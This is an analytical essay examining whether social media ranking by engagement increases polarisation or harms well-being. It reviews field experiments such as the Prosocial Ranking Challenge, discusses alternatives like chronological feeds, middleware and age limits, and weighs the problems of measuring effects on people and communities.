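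Over months and years, an engagement-based ranking might also change whom people follow and what they write, which a survey of a single day's tweets cannot measure. Chavalarias, Bouchaud and Panahi simulated these changes with a model calibrated on the accounts most active in French politics on Twitter in autumn 2021. Simulated users were more likely to read negative messages, shared messages close to their own opinions, adjusted their opinions after sharing and stopped following accounts they kept disagreeing with. When the recommender maximised predicted shares, users were overexposed to negative messages by up to 300 per cent and opinions polarised. The most toxic users also became more than twice as common among the most influential 1 per cent as in the whole population.

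Chavalarias and colleagues write that such a recommender "necessarily" has these effects, but this is true only inside their model. They assumed, for example, that opinions change only through interactions between users, which leaves out families, employers and elections. The simulation gives a coherent account of how ranking for engagement could polarise a society, and it includes the changes in networks that short experiments miss, but it doesn't measure how much any real society has changed.

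### Moving hostile posts up and down

Researchers can also test the ranking claim by changing where one kind of post appears in the feed. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports such an experiment, run on X in the summer before the 2024 US election and published in *Science* in 2025. A browser extension sent participants' feeds to a language model, which checked political posts for eight attitudes, such as animosity towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four.

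They ran two parallel experiments, each with its own control group. In one, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed, which reduced participants' exposure to them by 91 per cent. In the other, it added hostile posts, which increased exposure by 23 per cent. The experiments lasted ten days, with the feed unchanged for the first three, and 1,256 people completed them.

The main measure was a feeling thermometer, on which people rate a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The day after the experiment, people who had seen fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group did, and people who had seen more rated it 2.48 degrees colder. The 95 per cent confidence intervals, 0.15 to 4.06 and −4.79 to −0.17, only just exclude zero. When asked inside the feed, people reported feeling about 5 points less angry on a 100-point scale with fewer hostile posts,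 and about 5 points angrier with more. These differences in emotion had disappeared by the final survey. Likes, reposts and time on the site did not change significantly.

Removing nine tenths of the hostile posts had about as large an effect as adding a quarter more, in the opposite direction. The intervals are so wide that chance could easily explain the similarity in size. The added posts also differed in kind from the removed ones, since Piccardi and colleagues took them from other participants' feeds and chose ones that matched the reader's own politics.

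Both experiments support the ranking claim, though only supporters of the two main parties and people whose feeds already contained some politics were eligible. The evidence for a link to engagement is weaker. Piccardi and colleagues infer that an engagement-based algorithm probably already amplifies hostile political posts, because political posts attracted more engagement than other posts. But hostile political posts did not attract more engagement than moderate ones. On that evidence, an engagement-based feed would show people more political posts, and more hostile ones only because some political posts are hostile.

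### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

Stray has since tested his ideas in the field. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) report what they call the first direct comparison of several alternative algorithms on several platforms. They tested five rankers (programs that reorder, add or replace posts) on the feeds of US users of Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 presidential election. Three rankers came from a competition judged by academics. The team chose the other two, which use classifiers from Google's Jigsaw unit, and Jigsaw partly funded their testing.

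When a participant opened one of the sites in a desktop browser, an extension sent the text of the first few dozen posts to the researchers' server, which returned the altered feed after half a second. The extension also sent the control group's posts to the server, which returned them in their original order, so that any annoyance at the delay would affect everyone equally.

More than 250,000 people began the screening questions and about 17,000 installed the extension, but only 9,386 kept it for at least a week and met the other conditions for inclusion. The researchers assigned two sevenths of participants to the control group and one seventh to each ranker. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey in January 2025. People dropped out at similar rates in every group, so dropout is less likely to have biased the comparison between them, but those who stayed may not be typical users of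 these sites.

Stray and colleagues report the following differences from the control group, where an asterisk marks a result that is significant at the 5 per cent level:

| Ranker | What it did | Polarisation (SD) | Reported experiences (SD) | Time on X (minutes a day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | −0.015 | −0.025 | +0.15 |
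| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, threats and moral outrage | −0.042* | −0.016 | +0.48* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts with ones that defied stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans | −0.020 | −0.064* | +0.36* |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties' supporters to value | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.51* |
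| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets of varied politics, up to 15 per cent of the feed | −0.044* | −0.068* | +0.19 |
| All five together | | −0.027* | −0.038* | +0.32* |

The polarisation index combines feeling thermometers for both parties with questions about how comfortable people are having friends in each. Across all five rankers, the index fell by 0.027 SD. On the thermometers alone, the gap between people's own party and the other averaged about 40 degrees and shrank by 1.5, which is significant only at the 10 per cent level. About half of the fall in the index came from people feeling less warmly towards their own party, which counts as lower polarisation under the researchers' definition but does not mean more goodwill between the parties.

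Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5 degrees with the 2.1 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found, and suggest that such results may be replicating. But the 2.1 degrees is a change in warmth towards the other party, whereas the 1.5 degrees is a change in the gap between the parties.

The polarisation result is also fragile. The researchers registered ten primary outcomes in advance, and the published estimate implies a p-value of roughly 0.02, which would not be significant after a strict correction for ten tests. All five rankers moved polarisation in the same direction, but this is only partly reassuring because they share one control group. If that group happened to become slightly more polarised for unrelated reasons, all five rankers would seem to reduce polarisation. Among participants who hadn't used X in the two weeks before treatment, the effect was 0.015 SD and no longer significant.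 When the researchers excluded only people who used X for more than five minutes a week, it was again 0.027 SD.

The evidence that people had worse experiences is statistically stronger than the evidence that polarisation fell. Stray and colleagues asked whether participants had recently made a meaningful connection on each platform, learned something useful, come across something that affected them negatively or seen something they considered bad for the world. An index combining the answers fell by 0.038 SD, mainly because of the Add News and Challenging Stereotypes rankers. The researchers don't know why, but suggest that news is often unpleasant, that people dislike having their preconceptions contradicted and that the rankers may have displaced posts people valued. The ranker that moved toxic posts down reduced polarisation without making experiences significantly worse, which makes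 it the most promising of the five.

Most other outcomes didn't change significantly, including well-being, empathy with the other party and support for partisan violence. News knowledge didn't improve either, even among people whose feeds contained extra news. But Stray and colleagues report that general trust in other people rose slightly, by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale.

Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and time on Reddit by 0.20, while time on X rose by 0.32. The researchers call these effects on engagement small and conclude that economic trade-offs need not prevent healthier algorithms. The effects are small in minutes, but participants averaged only about five and a half minutes a day on Facebook in the browser, so their time there fell by around 7 per cent. A Facebook executive would probably not call that small, given that YouTube's staff thought a gain of 0.2 per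 cent worth having. Some of that time may have moved to phones, though, where the extension could not measure it.

The reported gain in time spent on X probably describes only the two bridging rankers, not all five. On all three platforms, the reported effects on time for the five rankers together match those for the two bridging rankers alone to within about a thousandth of a minute. A plain average of the five effects on X would be 0.13 minutes rather than 0.32, and Diverse Approval reduced time on X by half a minute a day. The match is probably because the statistical model compares people at the same stage of treatment on the same date, and only the two bridging rankers, which started a month before the others, had control users at the same stage.

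The challenge gives modest support to the ranking claim but tests the engagement claim only indirectly. The control group had the platforms' ordinary, largely engagement-based feeds, so the results suggest that some alternatives are slightly less polarising than these. But adding good journalism to a feed might reduce polarisation even if the original ranking had done nothing to increase it.

### Whether effects this small matter

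An effect of 0.027 SD would move a person from the population median to a position less polarised than about 51 per cent of the population. Stray and colleagues compare their result with the long-term trend, which makes it look more favourable. The gap between Americans' feelings towards the two parties has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year for four decades, so a reduction of 1.5 degrees reverses roughly two and a half years of growth. The comparison is fair, but the effect looks larger partly because the trend is slow. A platform that adopted the new ranking would also get the reduction only once, not every year.

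Other findings suggest the effects may be too small to matter. Stray and colleagues cite a recent review of attempts to reduce polarisation, in which the average shift was 5.4 degrees. They also acknowledge that some political scientists have found little connection between affective polarisation and support for undemocratic behaviour or violence. If those political scientists are right, even a much larger reduction in polarisation might change politics little.

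The opposing view is that even a small average effect can matter when a system reaches enough people. Most of the interventions in that review were single sessions, which have to reach people one by one and may wear off. A company can apply a new ranking to every user at once and leave it running. Facebook's voting message had a tiny average effect but still produced hundreds of thousands of votes.

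Votes can be added up, though, and it's less clear what a billion slight changes in feeling add up to. Small shifts in an average matter most when the harm comes from people at the extreme. Suppose polarisation follows a bell curve and the most polarised 2.3 per cent of people are the ones likely to cause harm. If everyone became 0.027 SD less polarised, that group would shrink by about 6 per cent, or some 140,000 people in a population of 100 million. That would be a worthwhile reduction, but it assumes that the most hostile people respond as much as everyone else. The challenge found no reduction in support for partisan violence, which is where such a benefit ought to appear.

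Stray and colleagues also expect a platform-wide change to have a larger effect than their experiment could detect. They altered feeds only on desktop computers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones. Their participants' friends still had the old ranking, and related experiments suggest that users who become less polarised then share less polarising posts. Most importantly, politicians and journalists had no reason to write differently for a few thousand volunteers, but might do so if a whole platform rewarded constructive posts. Milli and colleagues similarly note that the 2020 studies could not measure how a ranking changes what people produce.

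These are good reasons to think that experiments on scattered individuals miss part of the effect (a problem researchers call interference), but they don't establish how large the missing part is, or even that it would be beneficial. Writers might learn to produce posts that score well for compassion and curiosity while remaining as partisan as ever. Users who enjoy a fight might leave for another platform. The larger platform-wide effect is still a prediction, and it would be wrong to treat it as an observed result like the 0.027 SD effect.

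The evidence supports the weak version of Stray's claim, that companies should measure what their systems do. Two teams have shown that the ranking on X can shift political attitudes within weeks, and the challenge showed that well-intentioned changes can make people's experiences worse, which nobody would have known without asking them. The case for managing a platform to reduce polarisation is weaker, because the expected gain is small and some of the rankers have drawbacks of a similar size.

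It's weaker still if the aim is to improve people's lives in general. In 2019, Vendrov and Nixon estimated that people spent a combined 100 million years on Facebook, YouTube and Netflix each year. They assumed that better-aligned recommenders would improve that time by 1 per cent, which they thought conservative, and concluded that the existing ones deprived people of the equivalent of a million years of healthy life annually. Vendrov added that he had very low confidence in the meaning of such numbers, and both later conceded that the evidence of concrete harm was weak. Experiments since then have not confirmed the 1 per cent. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the estimated effect on well-being was −0.003 SD, plus or minus about 0.04, though the five rankers were designed to reduce polarisation and spread news rather than to improve well-being.

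## Whether they could be switched off, replaced or left to users

If people could turn off the ranking in their feeds, or hand it to someone they trusted, companies would have much less to monitor. Stray's third premise, that society is unlikely to abandon large optimising systems, therefore depends partly on how well these alternatives work.

### Chronological feeds

The simplest replacement for engagement-based ranking is to show posts in the order people wrote them. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer a version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling users. This version is usually a chronological feed or one that is the same for everyone. Moehring and colleagues report that these feeds are often hard to find and that few people use them.

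A chronological feed has no weights, so nobody can make it show angrier posts by changing one. But Moehring and colleagues cite studies in which chronological feeds exposed people to more abuse and more untrustworthy content, and Meta's 2020 experiment found that they had no significant effect on polarisation. Chronological order also doesn't suit every service, since on Netflix it would produce little more than a list of recent additions.

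A legal duty to offer a chronological feed gives the company no reason to make it good. If users try it, dislike it and go back, the company can claim they prefer ranking by engagement. Moehring and colleagues call the choice between chronological and engagement ranking a false one, because a platform could also rank posts by survey answers, by their quality or by whether people on opposing sides approve of them. These alternatives are also optimising systems, so someone would still need to check their effects.

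### User controls and outside rankers

Many platforms let users hide a post, block a keyword or ask for less of a topic. These controls address a fault in engagement-based ranking, which Moehring and colleagues compare to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and refills it, not knowing that the guest is trying to eat more healthily. A feed that learns only from clicks can likewise keep showing users what they are trying to avoid, and the controls let them ask for less of it.

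Stray considers user control essential but not enough. Most people leave most settings unchanged. If a platform has a billion users and 5 per cent of them adjust the ranking, the company still chooses the ranking for the other 950 million. Low uptake is partly the companies' fault, since studies on platforms have found that more people use controls that are easy to find. But even well-designed controls need default settings, which somebody has to choose.

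Stray also argues that people can manage only so many controls, which makes it hard to express a complicated idea of a good life through a panel. This part of his argument is weaker now, because language models have made controls in ordinary language practical, and he allowed in 2020 that such controls might help. A model like the one that picked out hostile posts on X could look for whatever a user asks for in a sentence. People with little time or information would still get less out of such a tool than others.

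Some reformers would let outside organisations do the ranking, an arrangement called middleware. A user might subscribe to a feed run by a newspaper, a church or a university while the platform continued to host the posts. Since 2023, Bluesky, a social network similar to X, has let anyone publish a feed for others to use. Middleware lets people reject a company's objective function without losing touch with their friends on the platform. However, outside rankers need money and objective functions of their own, and one with 100 million subscribers would itself be society-scale. If a platform refuses to cooperate, outsiders have to rely on tools like the browser extension in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which worked only on desktop computers.

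### When good individual choices add up badly

Stray's last argument about user control would hold even if everyone had perfect controls and used them. People can each choose what is best for themselves and still produce a result that is bad for the community. He cites the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who argued that individuals acting separately don't produce social goods unless shared norms also develop. In a feed, someone may sincerely prefer to hear only from their own side. When Milli and colleagues ranked tweets by what readers said they wanted, the feed became less angry and hostile, but it also contained fewer tweets from the other side, which could reinforce echo chambers. If millions of people get the feed they ask for, the two sides may understand each other less, and the political effects would reach everyone.

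The clearest evidence that individual choices can mislead in this way comes from an experiment on leaving a platform. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked more than 1,000 American college students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks, and gave them financial incentives to answer honestly. If everyone else stayed, users wanted an average of about $59 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram. But when asked about deactivating the accounts of students across their university, including their own, users were willing to pay an average of about $28 for TikTok and $10 for Instagram.

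For the average TikTok user, leaving alone is $59 worse than the present situation, and leaving together with the other students is $28 better. A user who is leaving therefore values the others' departure at $87, on average. Much of what looks like enjoyment of the app may be reluctance to be the only one without it. An economist who looked only at the $59 figure, or a product manager who looked only at hours of viewing, would conclude that TikTok makes these students better off.

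The experiment supports Stray's general point, but it tests the platform rather than its ranking. A student who wants TikTok gone from campus might be happy with a different feed, or might object to short videos however TikTok ranks them. People can also imagine four weeks without an app more easily than a world without it. Still, the experiment is a good argument for monitoring, because the researchers found the trap by asking students and could not have found it from click records.

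### Bans and age limits

If students stay on social media because nobody wants to leave alone, a rule that applies to everyone could let them all leave. This is probably the best argument for age limits. Parents who keep a 14-year-old off Instagram may cut the child off from classmates, but this matters much less if the classmates aren't on it either.

From 10 December 2025, Australia required platforms including Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts, with fines of up to A$49.5 million. By early 2026, governments or legislators in Denmark, France, Malaysia and Spain had announced or backed limits at 15 or 16. In the United States, Moehring and colleagues counted more than 75 bills on social media algorithms across 35 states in 2023 and 2024, many aimed at protecting young people. More than a dozen became law, and opponents challenged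 many of these laws in court.

An age limit may help teenagers sleep more, and lost sleep is one of the better-documented harms of heavy use. But it doesn't change how the feed ranks content. Australian children can still watch some videos without an account, and they get the same ranking as everyone else when they turn 16. The political effects that researchers have measured so far are mostly in adults, whom these laws don't protect. Moehring and colleagues propose a milder rule under which minors would by default get a recommender designed for their long-term benefit. A platform that hadn't measured enough to know what benefits them would have to give them a non-personalised feed instead.

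Governments have also banned particular platforms for everyone. India banned TikTok in June 2020, when the app had about 200 million users there, and within months Instagram and YouTube had both launched rival short-video feeds in the country. In the United States, Congress passed a law in 2024 requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell it or face a ban. The app shut down for less than a day in January 2025. A year later, a joint venture with mostly non-Chinese investors took over its American business and planned to retrain the recommendation algorithm on American users' data. Both governments were worried about China rather than engagement, so neither was trying to abolish the technology. Both cases still fit Stray's distinction between rejecting a particular system and rejecting the whole category.

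### Smaller platforms

Breaking up a large company would reduce the number of feeds that changed whenever its staff adjusted a weight. Users could also leave more easily if they had a similar service to move to. The US Federal Trade Commission tried to make Meta sell Instagram and WhatsApp, but in November 2025 a federal judge ruled that Meta did not have a monopoly, largely because it now competes with TikTok and YouTube.

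Smaller platforms would also be less able to fine-tune their feeds. The smallest effect that a test can reliably detect grows with the square root of the reduction in users, so cutting each test group from 16 million users to one million would raise it from 0.2 per cent of viewing time to about 0.8 per cent. A platform that size would miss many of the tiny gains that brought YouTube to a billion hours a day. It would miss small harms too, and ten small platforms that all ranked by engagement could together do as much damage as a large one without any of them noticing. Competition might also push each of them to pursue attention harder.

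Stray's third premise therefore looks sound as a forecast. But it rules out less than it seems to, because a government can set an age limit, require outside rankers and block a merger while companies go on ranking posts. Someone will still have to measure whether those policies worked, though it need not be the companies.

### Whether the frame settles too much

Stray's fourth premise is that ignorance and inaction are no better than imperfect measurement. A company that declines to measure well-being will still test changes to its feed and keep those that increase engagement. To show that ignorance is better, a critic therefore has to show that measuring is itself harmful, or that it leads to worse changes than the company would have made anyway.

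One such criticism concerns optimisation itself. An optimisation problem has an objective, a decision variable (whatever the decision-maker can change) and constraints, which rule some options out. Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, argue that people make value judgements when they specify each of these parts. In one of their examples, a city can either hire private bus companies that maximise profit, on condition that they provide some service to poor neighbourhoods, or run the buses itself and maximise access within a budget. Both approaches consider access and money, but the private companies have no reason to provide more access than the contract requires.

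The same thing can happen in a feed. Suppose a company has three possible rankings, and its staff have measured the engagement each one produces and the percentage of posts that are hostile:

| Ranking | Engagement | Hostile posts (%) | Engagement minus hostile posts | Engagement minus 3 × hostile posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 10 | 90 | 70 |
| B | 97 | 6 | 91 | 79 |
| C | 90 | 2 | 88 | 84 |

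If the company maximises engagement while capping hostility at 10 per cent, it will choose A. If it instead subtracts the percentage of hostile posts from the score, it will choose B, and if it subtracts three times that percentage, it will choose C. All three choices are "optimal" for the same data. The decision variable also matters. If the staff can change only the ranking, they will never consider removing the share button or closing the product, although Laufer and colleagues note that refusing to use a tool is sometimes the right choice.

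This is a serious objection to managing a platform with a formula, especially if the company presents the result as a technical finding, but a much weaker objection to monitoring. Anyone who publishes the first three columns of the table has decided that hostility is worth counting, but hasn't decided how much engagement is worth giving up to reduce it. Laufer and colleagues don't claim that the choices built into optimisation are always harmful, and they think that documenting a company's objectives can reveal problems. A company that ranks its feed by engagement has already made the same choices, usually without disclosing them.

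Monitoring still favours whatever is easy to count. The Ideas Letter's *The Cult of Optimization* quotes the technology writer Kevin Kelly's reply to the complaint that only intangibles such as meaningful happiness matter: "Meaningfulness is very hard to measure, which makes it very hard to optimize." That is a good reason to be careful with optimisation but a poor reason to neglect meaning, as a company that monitors only what it can count could easily do.

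### When the number takes over

People may also start to care about the metric instead of what it stood for. In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) describes how two friends of a relative wore step counters on a long European holiday, refused to go to the opera because it didn't involve enough steps, and cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached their daily goals. He doubts they ever consciously decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship.

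Nguyen calls this value capture. It happens when someone whose values are rich or still forming encounters a simplified version of them, often a number from an institution. They don't adapt this version to their own circumstances, and it comes to dominate their decisions. Unlike in Goodhart's law, the goal itself changes, so the person may no longer mind that the measure is poor.

Value capture can also affect whole institutions. Nguyen takes an example from the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, who studied the Human Development Index, a United Nations ranking of countries by quality of life. The committee behind the index published it with a long report explaining that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. Governments largely ignored the report and became intent on moving up the ranking, although no money or other concrete reward depended on it.

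The index is an awkward example for Stray, because the committee only measured and published. If a platform released a monthly polarisation score, politicians and journalists might treat it as the definition of a healthy society, even if the company never put it into an objective function. Value capture is therefore an objection to monitoring as well as managing. It is a stronger objection to managing, because a product team whose bonuses depend on a number has another reason to stop asking what the number is for.

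Nguyen himself provides part of the reply, since he doesn't count it as value capture when people use a number as a temporary tool and regularly check it against what they really want. Someone might count steps for a few months, then stop if they don't feel any better. Stray similarly wants organisations to practise what he calls double-loop learning, in which they learn how to reach their goals while continually reconsidering whether those goals are worth reaching. YouTube's managers did this when they kept a change that had reduced viewing time. But Nguyen also warns that people can go on describing their values in the old, rich terms while following the metric in what they do each day. A company that reviews its values every year could still be doing this.

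Stray's other safeguard, involving the community in choosing the metric, is of limited help. Nguyen describes taking part in a campaign to defend the humanities at a university, in an example he says is slightly fictionalised. The members' main aims were more humanities posts and a more diverse faculty, so they set targets of 5 per cent more posts and a 20 per cent increase in the representation of people of colour. Nguyen would also have liked to push for creative work and more varied intellectual interests, but a changing group of representatives could not track such vague aims for years. The group chose its own targets, and it left out the subtler aims because it needed goals that many people could understand and count. A platform that consulted a billion users would have the same problem on a far larger scale.

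Nguyen thinks large-scale targets are worth their drawbacks for problems such as climate change and vaccination, but not for matters such as taste in music or how to run a family, which individuals and small groups handle better. A platform could follow the same principle by tracking a few harms that almost everyone recognises, such as threats or lost sleep, and leaving each community to decide what a good conversation is. The new metrics would replace ones that users had no part in choosing and that already put them at risk of value capture. Nguyen's examples of this include people who join Twitter to have fun and end up caring about likes and followers.

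### Data on states of mind

A company that measures how its feed affects people's well-being has to learn how they feel, and it can use that knowledge against them. The historian Theodore Porter, whom the Ideas Letter essay cites, warned that those in power have often used numbers to turn people "into objects to be manipulated". In 2017, *The Australian* reported on a leaked Facebook document, prepared for advertisers, which described how the company could tell when teenagers felt insecure or worthless. Facebook replied that it did not let advertisers target people by their emotional state. But a model that predicts which posts will make someone lonely could be used, with much the same code, either to avoid those posts or to sell things to lonely people.

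The danger depends on how much the company needs to know about each person. A random sample of 10,000 users gives average life satisfaction on a 0-to-10 scale to within about 0.04 points, if the answers have a standard deviation of 2. An outside body could collect those answers without passing on any names. But a company that puts well-being into an objective function has to estimate how each post will affect each user. Platforms already do something like this when they use survey answers from a small share of users to predict how everyone else would rate a post.

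The objection is therefore strong against managing a feed by predicted feelings but weak against monitoring it by anonymous survey. A company can also manage its product without predicting individual users' feelings, by comparing average survey answers between two versions and launching the one with the better results. Someone could still use those averages to find out which designs make people anxious enough to keep scrolling. But a company that wanted to do this could already learn a good deal from its engagement data, and without surveys the people it harmed would have no survey results as evidence of the harm.

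## Measuring effects on people and communities

In an online discussion about aligning recommender systems with people's interests, an engineer who worked on Netflix's recommender asked how anyone would measure whether a recommender was aligned. The engineer was certain that people preferred Netflix's suggestions to random titles, which made the system aligned in a basic sense, but said that without a better measure nobody could know whether a change was progress. Another participant doubted that recommenders were aligned even in that sense, having tried to turn off YouTube's recommendations because they led to more viewing than intended. This participant suggested, as a minimum standard, that users should be better off with the recommender than without it.

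Even that is hard to check. Netflix knows who cancels, and the engineer argued that a company that depends on subscriptions has good reason to give people what they want. Suppose Netflix showed people more of the uplifting documentaries they say they want, and lost subscribers as a result. The cancellation figures would look the same whether those people had really wanted crime shows or had found better things to do with their evenings and were glad to leave.

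Stray's fifth premise is that knowing the effects of a society-scale system requires numbers. To apply the suggested standard, a company would need a numerical measure of how people are doing and a way to work out how much of any change in it the recommender caused.

### From clicks to national statistics

The metrics that a company records continuously for every user tend to be the furthest from what people care about. Metrics that come closer tend to cost more to collect and to change less in response to any one feed.

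Behaviour is limited evidence of how a platform affects people. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, summarise a day's discussion among 18 specialists, including staff from seven major platforms. They distinguish engagement with particular posts from retention, which measures whether people choose to come back to the platform, for example by counting how many open the app each day. Retention is better evidence of value than a click, since a misleading headline can win a click but may not bring the reader back tomorrow. However, people also return daily to apps they wish they could give up. A small fraction of users often produces most engagement, so a count of likes mainly reflects their tastes. Engagement also doesn't show why people liked something. If someone likes a picture of a singer at an awards ceremony,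 the company can't tell whether the attraction was the singer, the ceremony or the dress.

Platforms also score the posts themselves, for instance for toxicity or spam. Outsiders can do this too. When Facebook published lists of its 20 most-viewed posts and links in 2021 and 2022, the Integrity Institute found that between 60 and 80 per cent failed basic checks, for example because the account was anonymous or the material was copied. These scores measure what a feed contains, not how it affects readers. A politically diverse feed scores well for diversity, for instance, but Stray notes that exposure to opposing opinions can increase polarisation.

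A company can also ask people about single items, such as whether a post was worth their time. It usually surveys a random sample, so that the answers don't come mainly from enthusiasts. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used such surveys in ranking. To do this, they have to predict most users' answers, and one platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and real answers, which accounts for only 4 per cent of the variation in the answers. This is a serious limitation for ranking, but it doesn't affect a company that only wants to monitor, because it can average the real answers.

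Item surveys can also ask about effects on society. Facebook asked users whether particular posts were good or bad for the world, and found that users more often rated posts with very high reach as bad than the average post. But ratings of single posts don't show whether a whole session was worthwhile. A person may truthfully rate each of 80 short videos as worth watching and still regret the two hours they took. Readers also can't report how a post affected people who never saw it.

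### Asking about the past month

Surveys of recent experience cover the whole evening and the evenings before it. The *Social Media Index* (2023), from the University of Southern California's Neely Center, began with a nationally representative sample of 1,965 American adults. The center surveys them through an existing research panel, the Understanding America Study, and asks the same four questions about every service they use. This allows comparisons between services that a company can't make by surveying only its own users. The table gives results from the sixth wave, which ended in January 2025, and changes since the first wave in spring 2023, as reported in Motyl's *Social Media Experiences Across Nearly 2 Years*.

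| Experience in the past 28 days | Where it was most common | Significant changes |
|---|---|---|
| Something that affected the user negatively | X and Facebook | Down on Nextdoor |
| Content the user considered bad for the world | X (33% of users), Facebook (25%) | None |
| A meaningful connection with others | WhatsApp, FaceTime and text messages (more than half of users) | Up on WhatsApp (+11.6%), FaceTime (+6.7%), Snapchat (+6.2%), Instagram and text messages (+4.5% each) |
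| Learning something useful or important | YouTube (50.9%) and Reddit, in a statistical tie | Up on several services, including Reddit (+19.6%), X (+9.1%) and Pinterest (+6.9%) |

The ranking of the services is fairly stable and mostly plausible. People feel more connected on services for talking to friends than on services for watching strangers. In every wave, X had the highest rate of content that users considered bad for the world. But each answer is yes or no, so a death threat counts the same as a rude remark, and a platform could halve the number of threats without changing its score.

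It is also hard to tell why a score changes. X lost more than a quarter of its American adult users over the period, and those who left probably differed from those who stayed. Motyl suggests that more people may have learned something on X in the last wave because it covered a presidential election, but he says he can't isolate the causes of the improvements. *How negative experiences on social media changed in the last 12 months* reports that people who described their bad experiences in spring 2023 often mentioned a quarrel over a college basketball final, while a year later the most common new subject was Gaza. This suggests that people answered honestly, but also that bad news can worsen a platform's score.

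Some harms barely show up in the data companies log about content and behaviour. *Social Media Harm Abatement* (2025) lists ways to measure various harms of social media. For feeling worse about one's life after comparing it with other people's, it gives a survey question and five academic scales, but no metric that companies draw from content or behaviour. For the feeling of being manipulated, the closest such metric is time spent, including time spent by the heaviest users, which is only a rough indicator.

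### Life satisfaction and community indicators

The best-known measure of overall well-being is a single question about how satisfied people are with their lives these days, answered on a scale from 0 to 10. According to Stray, the answers correlate with how people make major decisions, are about equally reliable across cultures, and are informative enough for governments to use in evaluating policies. But the question covers all of life, so a slightly better feed will hardly change someone's answer, which also depends on their marriage, their back pain and their boss.

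Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes can alter how often people report particular experiences, such as harassment, but seldom change attitudes like well-being, satisfaction or polarisation enough for a typical experiment to detect. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, for example, the rankers changed answers to the Neely questions but had no detectable effect on a standard well-being questionnaire. Bad experiences on a platform may not matter much to people's lives, or they may matter by less than the study could measure. In either case, a company that monitored only life satisfaction would probably not detect an effect.

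The broadest indicators cover whole communities. The Better Life Index, compiled by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has 23 indicators in 11 areas of life. They include life satisfaction, air pollution, long-term unemployment, voter turnout, the homicide rate and whether people feel safe walking alone at night. In 2020 the IEEE, a professional association of engineers, published IEEE 7010, a recommended practice for assessing how autonomous and intelligent systems affect human well-being. It gathers existing measures from the OECD, the World Health Organization, the World Values Survey and other sources, so that engineers don't have to invent their own.

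Stray sees an advantage in this, because specialists argued for years over what these lists should contain. But he also notes that nobody designed them to capture the effects of news recommenders, and that the well-being frameworks then in use left out polarisation and tolerance. Voter turnout is one of the few indicators that a feed has been shown to change, through Facebook's voting message in 2010. Most of the others are too far removed from what a feed does for anyone to show an effect, so the engineer at Netflix could hardly use the homicide rate, for example, to choose between two rows of thumbnails.

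### Reliability and validity

Whatever the rung, a company needs to know whether its measure is reliable and valid. A reliable measure gives nearly the same result when nothing has changed. If people's answers to a life-satisfaction question swung between 4 and 8 depending on the weather, a single answer would be unreliable. A valid measure tracks what it is supposed to track. Bathroom scales that always show three kilograms too much are reliable but not valid.

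A large sample makes up for poor reliability, because random errors cancel out when researchers average many answers. If only half of the variance in the answers reflects real differences between people, a study needs twice as many participants as it would with a perfect measure. A large sample does not improve validity, because averaging more answers to the wrong question doesn't correct the error. Columbia University's column on metrics quotes the statistician John Tukey, who considered an approximate answer to the right question better than an exact answer to the wrong one.

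A constant error is often harmless when researchers compare two groups. If people exaggerate their happiness by half a point whichever feed they have, the difference between the groups stays the same. But the comparison can mislead when the change to the product also changes the error. Stray and colleagues note in their survey of values in recommender systems that placebo controls, which do nothing, can make users more satisfied, while users may fail to notice controls that have large effects. A team that judged its work by asking people whether they felt in control could therefore improve its results by adding a control that does nothing.

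Researchers can test a measure's validity by checking whether it agrees with related measures. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long Term User Value* (2025) recommends independent surveys that ask people whether they regret their time on a platform or feel they have lost control of it. If a company reports rising user satisfaction while an independent survey finds rising regret, at least one of the two measures is wrong.

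Measured polarisation can be badly misleading. Stray warns that it may fall only because minority voices have been silenced. Suppose a town's discussion group has 90 members from the majority and 10 from a minority. On a 100-degree feeling thermometer, the majority members feel 30 degrees warmer towards their own side than towards the other, and the minority members, who are regularly abused, feel 70 degrees warmer. The average gap is 34 degrees. The minority members then leave because of the abuse. The average gap among the remaining members is 30 degrees, so measured polarisation has fallen by more than a tenth, although nobody's feelings have changed.

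A measure based on posts would fail in the same way, because hostile exchanges stop when one side stops replying. The company could guard against this by continuing to survey people who leave and tracking who still posts. But it would first have to suspect the problem, and it would discover that faster by talking to a few former members than by using any index.

### What an average leaves out

Suppose a new ranking raises well-being by 0.01 SD for 95 per cent of users and lowers it by 0.19 SD for the other 5 per cent. The gains add 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095 to the average, and the losses subtract 0.05 × 0.19 = 0.0095, so the average doesn't change. On a platform with 100 million users, the company would see no effect while five million people became noticeably worse off. These might be people with eating disorders who now see more dieting videos. Moehring and colleagues propose requiring platforms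 outside the United States to measure and publish the total harm their recommenders do to at-risk groups.

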